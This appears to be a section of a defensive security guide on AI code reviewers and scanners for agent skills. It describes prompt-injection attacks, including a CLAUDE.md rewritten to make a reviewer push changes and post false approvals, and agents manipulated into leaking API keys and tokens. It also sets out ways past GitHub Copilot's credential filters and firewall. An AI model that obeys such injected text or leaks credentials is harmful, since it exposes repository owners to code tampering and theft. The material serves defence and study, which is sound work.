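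A language model reviewing a malicious change has to read the attacker's text, which may contain instructions for the model. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack in which text spread through a library's source code hijacked Claude Code and Codex while they were checking that library for security problems. The attacker's code then ran on the user's machine.

### The attack on ambient-code

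The maintainers of ambient-code/platform used Claude Code to review new pull requests automatically. On 28 February 2026, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request that replaced 109 lines of project documentation in `CLAUDE.md` with instructions for the reviewer, written in a friendly, casual tone. The instructions were to add a line to the README saying the injection had worked, commit and push that change, and post a comment saying the pull request was approved and ready to merge.

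The workflow checked out the fork's files, so the attacker's `CLAUDE.md` replaced the project's own. The workflow's prompt then told the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read `CLAUDE.md` as its master project instructions. According to Sharma, the model refused. Its review began with a warning that the file contained a prompt injection, and noted that a trivial edit to another script was only there to make the pull request look like a real contribution.

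The attacker then opened a second pull request that presented the instructions as ordinary project policy called "Claude Review Guidelines". The model refused again and told the maintainers not to merge. That review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39. The workflow kept the model's reasoning out of the log, but the job's summary page preserved it, so Sharma could quote it.

If the model had obeyed, its tool limits would have stopped most of the attack. It could run only four kinds of GitHub command, which let it view a pull request, show the changes, list issues and post a comment. It couldn't edit the README or push a commit, but it could have posted the false approval as a comment. GitHub's branch rules wouldn't have counted that as an approving review, though a hurried maintainer might have believed it.

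Four settings made the attack possible, and Sharma compares each with Anthropic's documentation for claude-code-action, the GitHub action that runs Claude Code in a workflow:

| Setting in the workflow | Effect | Anthropic's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request_target` as the trigger | A stranger's pull request started a job with the repository's privileges | Uses `pull_request` in its examples |
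| Checkout of the fork's branch | The model loaded the attacker's `CLAUDE.md` | Doesn't recommend it |
| `contents: write` | The job's token could change code | Uses `contents: read` |
| `allowed_non_write_users: '*'` | Any GitHub user could start the review | Calls it a significant security risk |

The prompt was a fifth mistake because it gave a file from the pull request the authority of project policy. The last setting in the table also triggered a security warning in the log, but the warning didn't stop the job.

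Two refusals are weak evidence of how often such an attack would fail, because if each attempt had a 50% chance of success, both would fail one time in four.

The model also refused instructions in two more issues, which the same attacker opened in datadog-agent. The workflow that sorted issues there also sent an explanation of each decision to Slack. In one issue, as described earlier, the attacker told the model to edit CODEOWNERS. In the other, the attacker told it to label every open issue and put a story about hackerbot-claw in the Slack message. The attacker evidently knew how the workflow operated, because both issues included the exact output file and fields it expected, along with text meant to cancel a defensive instruction in its prompt.

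Hamsen and colleagues concluded that a successful injection couldn't have reached sensitive secrets, created a pull request or put code into the repository. All four attempts on the two projects came from one attacker who made little effort to disguise the instructions, so they don't show how a model would respond to a more careful attacker.

### AI workflows that leaked credentials

Researchers have made several similar workflows leak credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that in April 2026 Aonan Guan disclosed an attack he named "Comment and Control", which he had found with help from Johns Hopkins University researchers, including Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Each agent read text that a stranger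 could write, ran in a job that held credentials, and could publish text that the stranger could see.

Anthropic's tool inserted the pull request title directly into the model's prompt. The model then published an API key and the repository token as findings in its review comment. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. Google's agent posted its API key in a public issue comment.

Guan got past all three protections that GitHub had added to Copilot. Techzine reports that a filter removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell commands but left them in the parent process, where a command could still read them. A secret scanner failed to recognise the credentials in the form the agent sent them, and the firewall allowed the push to GitHub, which leaked four credentials. Each of these protections blocks one route out of a job that still holds the credentials, so keeping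 the credentials out of that job is safer.

The Flatt Security finding was a flaw in the check on who could start the agent. By default, claude-code-action responds only to people with write access to the repository. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that the check also accepted any GitHub App, on the assumption that an administrator had installed it. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open issues in public repositories where nobody has installed it. An attacker could therefore use one to start the agent, inject instructions through the issue, and obtain a token with write access to the code. The action's own repository was among the vulnerable ones, so an attacker could have spread malicious code to every project that used the action.

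RyotaK also found `allowed_non_write_users: "*"`, the setting from ambient-code, in an example workflow for sorting issues that Anthropic had published and many projects had copied. With this setting, an attacker didn't need an app, and credentials could leak through the job's public summary page, the kind of page where Sharma learned about the refusals. Sharma writes that no official example uses the setting, but Anthropic may have removed it by then, since RyotaK reported the problem in January 2026.

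Anthropic fixed the app check within four days and dealt with the other problems by version 1.0.94. It turned the summary off by default, removed credentials from the environment of commands that Claude Code starts, and made the action ignore issues edited after the workflow starts. Meanwhile, on 17 February, an attacker exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, another coding agent. RyotaK still advises against the setting, even in jobs with few permissions. He says he has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system.

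Elad Meged of Novee Security studied what happens after an agent program has approved an action. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he tested the vendors' own repositories in their default or recommended configurations. Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets. In Google's Gemini CLI, an operator's restriction had no effect when the command ran, and Google's advisory has the maximum severity of 10. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, one stage of a workflow could write files that the next stage loaded as trusted context.

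Meged traces all three to the same cause. A program might approve a command because it only reads data, and a later step might publish the command's output by default. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they leak whatever the command read. Anthropic patched each flaw he reported, and he then found another route. He proposes checking again when a later step uses the result. For a team with a model reviewer, this means tracing everything the model can write to the job that reads it and checking that job's permissions.

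Novee and Flatt both sell security testing, so they benefit from alarming results. Even so, Anthropic paid rewards for both firms' findings, and Google published an advisory that covers Novee's finding in Gemini CLI.

### How BewAIre works and how often it is wrong

Datadog's BewAIre, which raised the alarm about hackerbot-claw's pull requests, has a safer design for this purpose. It is a separate system that receives events from GitHub, reads the changes and sends alerts to Datadog's security team. It began as a single model that read each change with some details about its author. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, describe the current version, which works in two stages:

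1. A cheap, fast model reads every change and decides only whether anything looks suspicious. If nothing does, the review ends there.
2. A stronger model investigates the suspicious changes. It can look at earlier commits, the contributor's history and the packages that the change adds. It can also check whether someone added a commit and then reversed it to keep it out of the final diff.

In one pull request to datadog-iac-scanner, the first stage detected the command in the file name. The second stage found that the author's account was seven days old and had no followers.

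The second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% on a test set of 690 changes and cut false alarms from 17 to none. These figures imply that errors fell from 18 to one, and that each version missed one malicious change. The second stage can't correct such misses because it only receives changes that the first stage has flagged. Datadog doesn't say how many of the 690 changes were malicious, so the miss rate is unknown. One miss would be 5% of 20 malicious changes but only 0.5% of 200.

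The figures for the earlier version are incomplete in similar ways. Lamb and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.03%, down from over 10% in the first prototypes. At 10,000 pull requests a week, that is about three false alarms instead of more than 1,000. The figure presumably comes from live use, because 0.03% is about one in 3,300 and their test set contained only hundreds of pull requests.

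They also report balanced accuracy above 93.5%, which is the average of the share of malicious changes flagged and the share of harmless changes passed. If the reviewer passed every harmless change, it could still have missed up to 13% of the malicious ones. On a different task, checking complete software packages, Doutre and colleagues report that the newer version detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious examples.

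Datadog built these test sets itself and doesn't report results for agent components separately. Its staff also attacked the reviewer with prompt injections, but it doesn't publish how often the attacks succeeded. BewAIre is therefore good evidence that a model can review a large volume of changes with few false alarms, but weaker evidence that it can catch a malicious `CLAUDE.md`.

A team copying the design should send every agent component straight to the second stage. The first stage splits large changes into pieces, usually at file boundaries, so it could miss harm that appears only when a `SKILL.md` is read together with its script. The extra cost is small, since Datadog estimates about $0.17 for a second-stage investigation of a package of 5,000 tokens, or a few thousand words.

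Datadog also had to add an ordinary program to the first stage, because the model accepted web addresses that closely resembled the company's own. The program compares every address in a change with a list of likely imitations and passes the result to the model.

### How often injections succeed against current models

Hamsen and colleagues quote success rates for injections against three Claude models: 21.7% within 100 attempts for Opus 4.6, 40.7% within 100 attempts for Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% within only 10 attempts for Haiku 4.5. Those figures date from early 2026, and newer models resist injection much better.

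Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer benchmark. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, says that Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. It has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and the control of graphical programs. It replaced an older benchmark that Claude models had nearly mastered, so the early-2026 figures aren't directly comparable. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results:

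| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

A single attack attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who tried once in each of 1,000 repositories would succeed in about two, and trying takes almost no effort.

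Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. It also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions and refused malicious requests least often of the models tested. This could matter for a reviewer that loads a hostile `CLAUDE.md` as project guidance, because the instructions then look more like a request from the project than text from a stranger. Anthropic has since released newer models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a team should check the card for the version it uses.

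OpenAI's models rank differently in its own tests. In its August figures, attacks hidden in emails, files, repositories or tool output succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On the benchmark that Anthropic used, Sol was the most resistant of the GPT-5.6 models. Sol's 3.77% and 20.0% can't be compared directly, because the first is an average success rate and the second counts any success within 15 attempts.

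The setting can affect whether an attack succeeds more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model controlled a graphical program without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, although some attacks in the broader benchmark succeeded.

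A review job that only reads text most resembles the restricted coding environment, which is encouraging. But these tests mostly measure whether a model carries out an attacker's instruction, and none of the figures measures how easily an attacker could get the reviewer to overlook something. That may be all an attacker needs, and passing off an upload as a routine backup could be easier than making the model steal a key.

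### Designing the review job

Since some injections will succeed, the job should limit what a hijacked reviewer can do.

1. Load instruction files from the base branch. The reviewer should start in a copy of main and receive the proposed files as text to examine. Claude Code's trust prompt is no substitute, since Anthropic confirmed, in a reply quoted in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*, that trusting a folder also covers other branches checked out there later.

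2. Keep credentials where the model can't read them. The program that calls the model needs an API key, but the model itself doesn't. If it only receives text and returns text, it has no way to look up the key. An agent that can run commands or open any file may find it.

3. Give the model few tools, or none. If it needs to read files, Hamsen and colleagues recommend naming the exact files instead of allowing all reading. Trail of Bits' *Agentic Actions Auditor* warns that an attacker can misuse even a simple permitted command to send data out, so a short list of commands isn't automatically safe.

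4. Accept only an answer in a fixed form. A later step should never run the model's text as a command or publish it without checking it.

5. Let an alarm block the merge. A timeout, an empty answer or an answer in the wrong form should block it too.

6. Never count the absence of an alarm as a person's approval.

The last step of the review could be as simple as this:

```yaml
- name: Check the reviewer's answer
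  run: test "$(cat verdict.txt)" = "no finding"
```

The step fails if the file is missing or contains anything other than those two words. The shell treats the model's answer as a value and doesn't execute it. The step can't verify the answer, because a hijacked model can also write "no finding". Under the sixth rule, the project would then have the same protection as it would without a model reviewer. An attacker could also use an injection to cause a false alarm, but that would only block the attacker's own pull request.

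When a pull request comes from a fork, a job under the safe `pull_request` trigger has no secrets, so it has no API key for calling a model. A company can solve this with a separate service, as Datadog did. A small project can call the model from the second workflow described earlier, which starts after the scan and never checks out the fork. In that workflow, one job without write permission fetches the changes as text and calls the model. Another job checks the model's answer and sets a status on the pull request, because the workflow's result doesn't appear there automatically. The branch rules can then require that status.

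Hamsen and colleagues publish a sample workflow that labels pull requests by their titles and follows most of these rules. The model may read one file and write to another, a later step accepts only one of three category names, and only the last step receives the token explicitly. The sample needs two changes before a team adapts it for security review. It uses `pull_request` with a stored API key, so it won't work for pull requests from forks. It also gives the whole job permission to request a signed identity statement, which RyotaK showed an attacker could exchange for a token with write access. Giving the action a read-only token should make that permission unnecessary, but a team should test this.

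The same guide advises writing untrusted text to a file instead of placing it in the prompt. This avoids the mistake in Anthropic's review tool, where a title became part of the instructions. But the model still reads the text, so an injection can still work, as RyotaK's did on a model that fetched the issue through a tool.

Teams that run AI workflows can check them with the Trail of Bits tool, a free skill for Claude Code. It looks for nine weaknesses, including open access for all users, unsafe checkouts, and untrusted text that reaches the prompt through an environment variable. It examines the workflow files but doesn't test a live injection, and it needs the same review as any other skill before installation.

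### Letting a model approve low-risk changes

There is a reasonable case for letting a model approve some changes alone. People who approve dozens of spelling corrections a day stop reading them carefully. If a model approved those corrections, reviewers would have more time to check changes to hooks and workflows. BewAIre's results also suggest that a model may catch more malicious changes than a tired person, though Datadog hasn't published a direct comparison.

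An attacker can test a malicious change against a model before submitting it. Anyone can rent the same model, guess at the prompt or read it in a public workflow, and revise the change until the model accepts it. None of these trials appears in the project's logs. The published success rates count attempts against the target, but an attacker who rehearses elsewhere may need only one. If a person must also approve the change, the attacker has to deceive someone they can't rehearse against.

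Low-risk changes are also hard to define. A fixed rule has to identify them from the file paths, the author and the size of the change, because an injection could also influence the model's decision about which changes are low-risk. Even documentation changes can be risky, since a `CLAUDE.md` may import a design document and agents read README files while they work. The pull request in the first section's invented example consisted mostly of spelling corrections, so it could have looked low-risk too.

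Model approval can be acceptable for files that no agent component imports and no build or release job runs, if the author already has write access and the ordinary scan has passed. However, an attacker with a stolen account could then change those files without deceiving a second person. Agents may also read the files during a task, so the paths where model approval is allowed should contain as little free text as possible, such as lists of test data rather than manuals.

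A team can test the arrangement before relying on it. Datadog ran BewAIre for several months while security staff checked each alert. Similarly, a team can record which changes the model would have approved while people still review every change, and include some harmless test changes that imitate attacks. One wrongly approved test change is enough reason to narrow the permitted paths or drop the idea. If the test goes well, people should still read a random sample of the approved changes, and the team should repeat the test whenever it switches models.

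## How accurate the scanners are and when a finding should block

Datadog could test BewAIre on its own pull requests, but most projects will install someone else's scanner and have to judge it from published measurements. The four most detailed studies, all from 2026, tested complete skills, not pull requests that edit an existing `AGENTS.md`, so their results are only a rough guide to how accurately scanners judge those edits.

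### Code scanners and prompt injection

Many projects already scan their program code for security flaws. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compared three such scanners with SkillScan, the researchers' own tool for skills, which combines rules with a language model. They used 100 skills, 50 of which they had judged vulnerable.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Recall on prompt injection |
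|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit (Python code) | 91.2% | 58.0% | 0% |
| Semgrep (many languages) | 87.4% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Snyk Code (commercial) | 84.8% | 68.0% | 0% |
| SkillScan | 86.0% | 82.0% | 78.6% |

The zeros are believable because the first three tools look for flaws in code and don't interpret the instructions in `SKILL.md`. A project that runs only Semgrep should assume it has no protection against malicious natural-language instructions.

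The other figures are less reliable. In one appendix, the researchers say they did not compare SkillScan with these tools and had only tried Bandit informally on 50 skills, but a later appendix presents the comparison. The precision figures also don't correspond to whole numbers of skills. Bandit's recall means it found 29 of the 50, and a precision of 91.2% would then require 2.8 false alarms. "Vulnerable" also includes careless work, such as an unpinned dependency, so none of these figures measure recall for malicious skills.

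Another SkillScan test in the same paper is better documented. Two researchers independently labelled 200 skills without seeing the tool's results, and a third helped them settle 34 disagreements. SkillScan found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and flagged 8 of the other 137, a false positive rate of 5.8%. Its recall ranged from 78.4% for prompt injection to 86.7% for data theft, and its precision ranged from 84.1% to 91.3%. Each class had only 28 to 45 examples, so these differences could be due to chance.

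### Rules without a language model

*SkillsMetric* tests a scanner that uses only rules and statistics. The researchers made 266 malicious skills, 199 of them by inserting an attack into a real skill, and took 2,000 presumably harmless ones from a public collection. The scanner scores each skill from 0 to 100 and flags scores of 25 or more. It found 166 of the malicious skills, a recall of 62.4%. Its precision of 63.4% implies about 96 false alarms, or a false positive rate of 4.8%. Repeating the test on five separate portions of the data gave a precision of 89.4% at almost the same recall, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

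Recall varied widely between types of attack:

| Type of attack | Found |
|---|---|
| Sending data out | 26 of 28 |
| Code hidden by steganography | 26 of 28 |
| Dangerous command in plain text | 24 of 29 |
| Lasting backdoor | 7 of 11 |
| Encoded code | 13 of 29 |
| Prompt injection | 5 of 12 |
| Running a remote script | 8 of 29 |
| Changing the system's environment | 2 of 9 |
| Deleting or damaging files | 0 of 11 |

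The tool misses file deletion because clean-up scripts use the same commands. Its poor result for remote scripts is more surprising, since a download that leads straight to execution is easy to recognise. The scoring method probably explains part of it. The tool adds up five kinds of evidence. Pattern matching can contribute at most 15 points, and only data tracing can reach 25 by itself, so a skill with one plainly dangerous line can stay below the threshold. In a merge gate, it is better to let a few reliable rules block on their own than to add everything into one score.

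### Adding a language model

In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) tested four scanners on 345 skills with known injections. They made 180 with their own tool, which added nine types of attack to each of 20 skills, and took 165 from the Skill-Inject benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues. They had a record of every inserted passage, so they could check whether a scanner had found the attack or flagged something else in the skill.

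These are the results on the 165 Skill-Inject samples:

| Scanner | Flagged the skill | Found the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, no model | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, no model | 80.0% | 30–32% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 79% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard, Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.8% | 47–86% |
| SkillSecurer, Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |

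The ranges reflect findings too vague to match to the injection with certainty. Even so, the model clearly makes a large difference. SkillSecurer also found all 180 of the other injections, but both perfect scores overstate its accuracy. The researchers had chosen Sonnet 5 because it did best on the same 165 samples, and had built the other 180 from skills in which SkillSecurer found nothing to report. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, it found 97.0% of the 165 and 91.7% of the 180. With that model, it caught all 20 data-theft injections in the second set but only 15 of the 20 that exposed credentials.

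In a test for false alarms, SkillSecurer flagged 45 of 130 skills (34.6%) that another benchmark had labelled normal. Human reviewers upheld 74 of its 87 findings as real weaknesses, but considered none of them malicious. Those findings would help someone improve the skills, but a gate meant to stop attacks would hold up about a third of harmless submissions if it blocked on them.

### Running the skill as well

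*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026) added a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent tries out the skill while the system records what happens. The study used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that were kept out of development. It took the labels from the skills' source collections without rechecking them.

| Scanner | Malicious skills found (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
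|---|---|---|
| Microsoft OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |
| YARA, with public malware rules | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, no model | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, small local model | 68 | 40 |
| New system, skill text only | 54 | 21 |
| New system, text and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| New system, text and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| New system, all evidence | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record brought the largest improvement, but some of that gain may come from having a stronger model read the skill rather than from running the code. The agent in the sandbox used Claude Opus 4.8 and skipped steps it considered unsafe, and its remarks became part of the evidence. The sample is also small, so five false alarms among 60 skills are compatible with an underlying rate of about 4% to 18%. The study doesn't break down its results by class of attack.

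One of the five false alarms was a research skill whose instructions included a vendor's own command for downloading and running an installer. In its report, the system labeled the command benign in one finding and malicious in another, then scored the skill 92 out of 100. A project that uses a sandbox also has to run it separately from the read-only scan, on a machine without credentials.

### Why the figures disagree

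When run without a model, Cisco's scanner found 91% of the malicious skills in one study and flagged 0.6% in another. The samples differed, and the settings or versions probably did too. In the November study, more than half of the harmless skills triggered an alert, but the 180 skills that Mecca and colleagues had themselves injected produced only 13 findings in total.

The choice of samples can greatly change a scanner's measured accuracy. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills, most of them generated by a program and then run to confirm that the attack worked. Counting only the 703 skills found in the wild changed VirusTotal's recall by 66 percentage points, because a single cryptocurrency-theft campaign dominated that group. The best scanner designed for skills found 98.4% of attacks in code but did far worse on prompt injection. Generated samples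 cover more types of attack, but they may share patterns from the program that wrote them, which a scanner can detect.

In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled malicious skills from 11 public sources and trained text classifiers on them. On sources left out of training, the best classifier found 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. It had apparently learned to flag unfamiliar writing. A scanner could likewise flag instructions because they are written in a project's own style.

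All four main studies also come from researchers testing their own tool. Where the studies include competitors, the new tool outperforms them. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers know their own tool's best settings and tend to choose samples that suit the problem they set out to solve.

The studies also count different things. Some count flagged skills, while Mecca and colleagues also count located injections. *SkillAudit* (2026) tests its scanner on 186 findings in 29 skills. SkillSecurer's false alarm rate is 14.9% when counting findings that reviewers rejected and 34.6% when counting harmless skills that were flagged. For a merge gate, the useful unit is the pull request, because a single false finding is enough to block it.

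Attackers who adapt to a scanner lower its recall below any of these figures.

### What a flag means when attacks are rare

More than half of the skills in the November test were malicious. Hardly any changes in an ordinary repository are malicious, so most flags there will be false alarms even if the scanner is good.

An illustrative project has 1,000 changes to agent components a year, 2 of them malicious. A scanner with 90% recall catches 1.8 of the malicious changes on average. With a 5% false positive rate, it also flags about 50 of the 998 harmless changes, so about 3.5% of the 52 flagged changes are malicious. With a 0.5% false positive rate, it flags about 7 changes, and about 27% of those are malicious.

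The table applies some of the measured rates to the same project:

| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | Flags a year | Malicious share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 90% | 5% | 52 | 3.5% |
| Illustrative, fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.5% | 7 | 27% |
| SkillsMetric | 62% | 4.8% | 49 | 2.5% |
| November system, all evidence | 85% | 8.3% | 85 | 2.0% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, no model, November test | 91% | 55% | 551 | 0.3% |

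The November system had 93% precision in its own test but has only 2% here, with the same recall and false positive rate. In the earlier field study, a similarly low share of flagged skills, 3.7%, was confirmed.

Perfect recall would raise the malicious share of alerts from the first scanner in the table only from 3.5% to 3.9%. Reducing false alarms helps far more. A reviewer who sees 28 false alarms for every real attack will probably start to dismiss every alert, which makes the scanner's recall irrelevant.

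### Which findings should block

No scanner in these studies is accurate enough for every flag to block a merge outright, so the response to a flag should depend on how often the kind of trace found has an innocent explanation.

| Response | Findings |
|---|---|
| Block until someone removes the content or changes the approved list | Invisible characters where the project doesn't permit them; hooks, tool servers and settings that aren't on the approved list; options that turn off permission checks; code that decodes text and runs it |
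| Block until a named reviewer accepts the finding | Credentials that reach a network call; download-and-run commands; orders to hide an action; anything that only a model has flagged |
| Record without blocking | Dependencies without a fixed version; incomplete descriptions; sensitive functions with no connection to anything suspicious |

A project that has banned download-and-run commands in its agent components can move them to the first row.

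Many scanners label findings by severity, which describes how much harm a finding could do if it is real. A "high" label alone is therefore not enough reason to block. *Agent Skills in the Wild* rates both disguised code and code that collects environment variables as high severity, though some legitimate scripts need to collect those variables. Of 31,132 public skills, 5.2% had at least one high-severity pattern. The researchers ran 25 of the cases in which the scanner was most confident. Eighteen behaved maliciously, four were inconclusive, and three were legitimate security tools.

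The same study applied a stricter test, which required high severity, a model confidence of at least 0.8, and problems in at least two categories. Only 87 skills, or 0.3%, met it. A project could block automatically on this test, but the paper doesn't report how many malicious skills it would miss. Other findings should still go to a reviewer.

A team that runs several scanners still has to decide when a finding should block a merge. *After the Party* (2026) compares three scanners on 61,990 skills in a public registry. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the skills, but all three flagged only 446. Blocking on a finding from any one scanner would therefore stop 39% of these skills. Requiring all three to flag a skill would stop fewer than 1%, but would let through any attack that only one scanner can detect.

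The second row of the policy needs a way to record the reviewer's decision. A code owner already has to approve every component change, but may do so without opening the scan's log. It is safer to keep the required check failing until a named reviewer adds an exception to a list in the scanner's repository. The entry should identify the rule, the reviewer and the hash of every file in the component, so that a later edit brings the finding back. The workflow can read this list from that repository's protected main branch while the scanner's code stays pinned to a commit.

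A model's verdict can change between runs. SkillScan's model gave the same answer three times in a row for 94.5% of the skills it examined. A contributor could exploit this inconsistency by pushing trivial edits until a run passes. Once a model has flagged a pull request, the finding should therefore stay open until the reviewer closes it, even if later runs pass.

### Starting in report-only mode

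If a new check blocks legitimate changes in its first week, the team will soon look for ways around it. A project can avoid this by having the scanner only report findings for a while before it can block merges. Code-owner approval should already be required during this period, because it doesn't depend on the scanner.

1. Scan the agent components that are already on the main branch. Somebody should examine every finding and either correct the file or record an exception for its exact contents. Otherwise, the first person to fix a typo in an old skill will be blocked by a line that someone else wrote years ago.

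2. Run the scanner over past changes to those files. This takes an afternoon and can supply years of examples. A person still has to look at what it flags, since an old change may have been malicious.

3. Scan new pull requests without making the check required. The job should record its findings and finish successfully, so that contributors don't get used to merging past a red cross.

4. Turn on blocking one rule at a time, starting with those that had no false alarms. The team should set a date for this at the outset, because nobody is forced to end a report-only period.

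The second and third steps also provide the data for setting thresholds. *SkillsMetric* chose its cutoff in a similar way. It scored 138,133 public skills, found that 95% scored below about 17, and set the limit at 25, which flagged 1.75% of them. It proposes blocking automatically from 45, which about 0.3% reached. Most of the highest-scoring skills were legitimate security tools, so a project that develops such tools should expect more false alarms and may need a higher limit.

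A small project's history can't prove that a rule has a very low false positive rate. If a rule raises no false alarms in *n* harmless changes, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 5% after 60 harmless changes with no false alarms, and 0.5% after about 600. With fewer changes than that, it makes more sense to estimate how many findings the reviewers can examine properly each month, and to move the noisiest rules to the record-only tier until the reviewers can keep up.

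### When the scanner fails to run

Scanners that rely on a model fail quite often. In the tests by Mecca and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash caused 26 of 165 scans to fail, mostly by returning an empty or unusable answer. Tencent's scanner with DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on 37 of 180 skills. Claude Fable 5 couldn't be used because its safeguards against cyber misuse stopped every run. Cisco's scanner failed on 8 of 180 skills even without a model.

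These failures have to block component changes, as in the earlier designs, because otherwise an attacker could get past the scan with a file that crashes the scanner. The job can retry once or twice before blocking the change.

An outage at a model provider shouldn't stop the whole project. The step that lists the changed files needs no outside service, so it can still pass pull requests that don't affect any component. The list has to include files that components import or run. For an urgent component change, a named reviewer can read the files in full and record an exception for that version, with the reason.

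The time limit also affects how often a scan fails. In the November study, the model's part of the analysis took a median of 109 seconds, but one run in ten took more than 290 seconds and one in twenty took more than 434. A five-minute limit would have cut off between 5% and 10% of the runs, even without counting time in the sandbox. A team can record these times during the report-only period and set the limit well above the slowest normal run.

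### Testing the gate with harmless samples

The two test pull requests described earlier show that the gate works when it is first set up. Months may then pass without an attack, so the project also needs a set of samples that it can run repeatedly.

Each blocking rule should have at least one sample that contains the trace it looks for but is harmless even if an agent obeys it. For example, an instruction can tell the agent to send the word "test" to an address ending in `.invalid`, a suffix reserved for names that don't exist. A hidden-text sample can hide a greeting. The set should also include ordinary files that resemble attacks, such as a deployment script, to show whether false alarms have increased.

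The test has to check which line the scanner reported, because a scanner can flag a sample for the wrong reason, as SkillSpector often did when it ran without a model. If the scanner uses a model, the test should run each sample several times, because a single correct answer may be luck.

These tests belong in the scanner's repository and should run whenever somebody changes the rules, the prompt or the model. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports results for one scanner with several models, and the false positive rate varied particularly widely between them. A model upgrade can therefore change the gate's behaviour even if the rules stay the same. It also helps to hide a few samples from the people who write the rules, who might otherwise fit the rules to the test.

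Testing the scanner alone doesn't show that GitHub will block the merge, so someone should repeat the earlier pull request test with one of the samples about once a month and after any change to the workflow or branch rules. A second pull request should deliberately make the scanner fail, for instance with a file that isn't valid text. The tester then closes both pull requests and deletes their branches so that no colleague's agent loads the samples later.

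## How reviewers should handle a finding

Even the findings that scanners rate most severe are usually harmless. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* examined the five skills rated most severe by each of eight scanners, 40 results in all, and found none malicious. In 31 of them, the scanner had correctly found a risky pattern, but the pattern had a legitimate purpose. About a dozen of the results were security tools that contain attack patterns to detect them. An AI agent made these judgements, so the exact counts are uncertain, but they suggest that a reviewer will often find the reported text in the file and then have to work out what it is for.

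### Hold the merge

If the required check has failed, GitHub already blocks the merge. If the finding came from a person or an optional check, the reviewer should choose "Request changes". When an administrator requests changes, GitHub blocks the merge until the same administrator approves. But if that person is away, anyone with write access can dismiss the blocking review, so a project should limit dismissals to named people in its branch settings. The reviewer should also turn off automatic merging for the pull request, or GitHub will merge it as soon as it meets the last requirement.

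The reviewer's comment should give the file, the line and the rule without quoting the suspicious text. Agents read pull request comments, so a quoted instruction could hijack them just as the original could.

### Read the file as raw text

The reviewer then reads the whole file, along with anything it imports or runs. She shouldn't check out the branch or ask her coding agent about it. The AI Now Institute built an exploit that only required a user to ask an agent to assess a library's code.

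These commands show a proposed `AGENTS.md` safely, with 123 standing for the pull request's number:

```
git fetch origin pull/123/head
git show FETCH_HEAD:AGENTS.md |
  python3 -c 'import sys; [print(ascii(line)) for line in sys.stdin]'
```

The first command downloads the proposed version without changing any file in her folder. The second prints the text with every non-ASCII character, including accented letters and emoji, shown as a visible code. If she prefers an editor, GitHub suggests Visual Studio Code, which highlights hidden characters by default. She should save the file with a `.txt` extension in an empty folder and open only that file.

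Printing the character codes also exposes lookalike letters, which a search for invisible characters can miss. daniel.haxx.se's *Detecting malicious Unicode* describes how James Fuller, a contributor to the download tool curl, replaced one letter of a web address with a Unicode character that looked identical. He included the change in a larger clean-up of scripts as a lesson for the team, and no reviewer or CI job detected it. GitHub's diff marked the line as changed, but nobody could see the difference between the two addresses.

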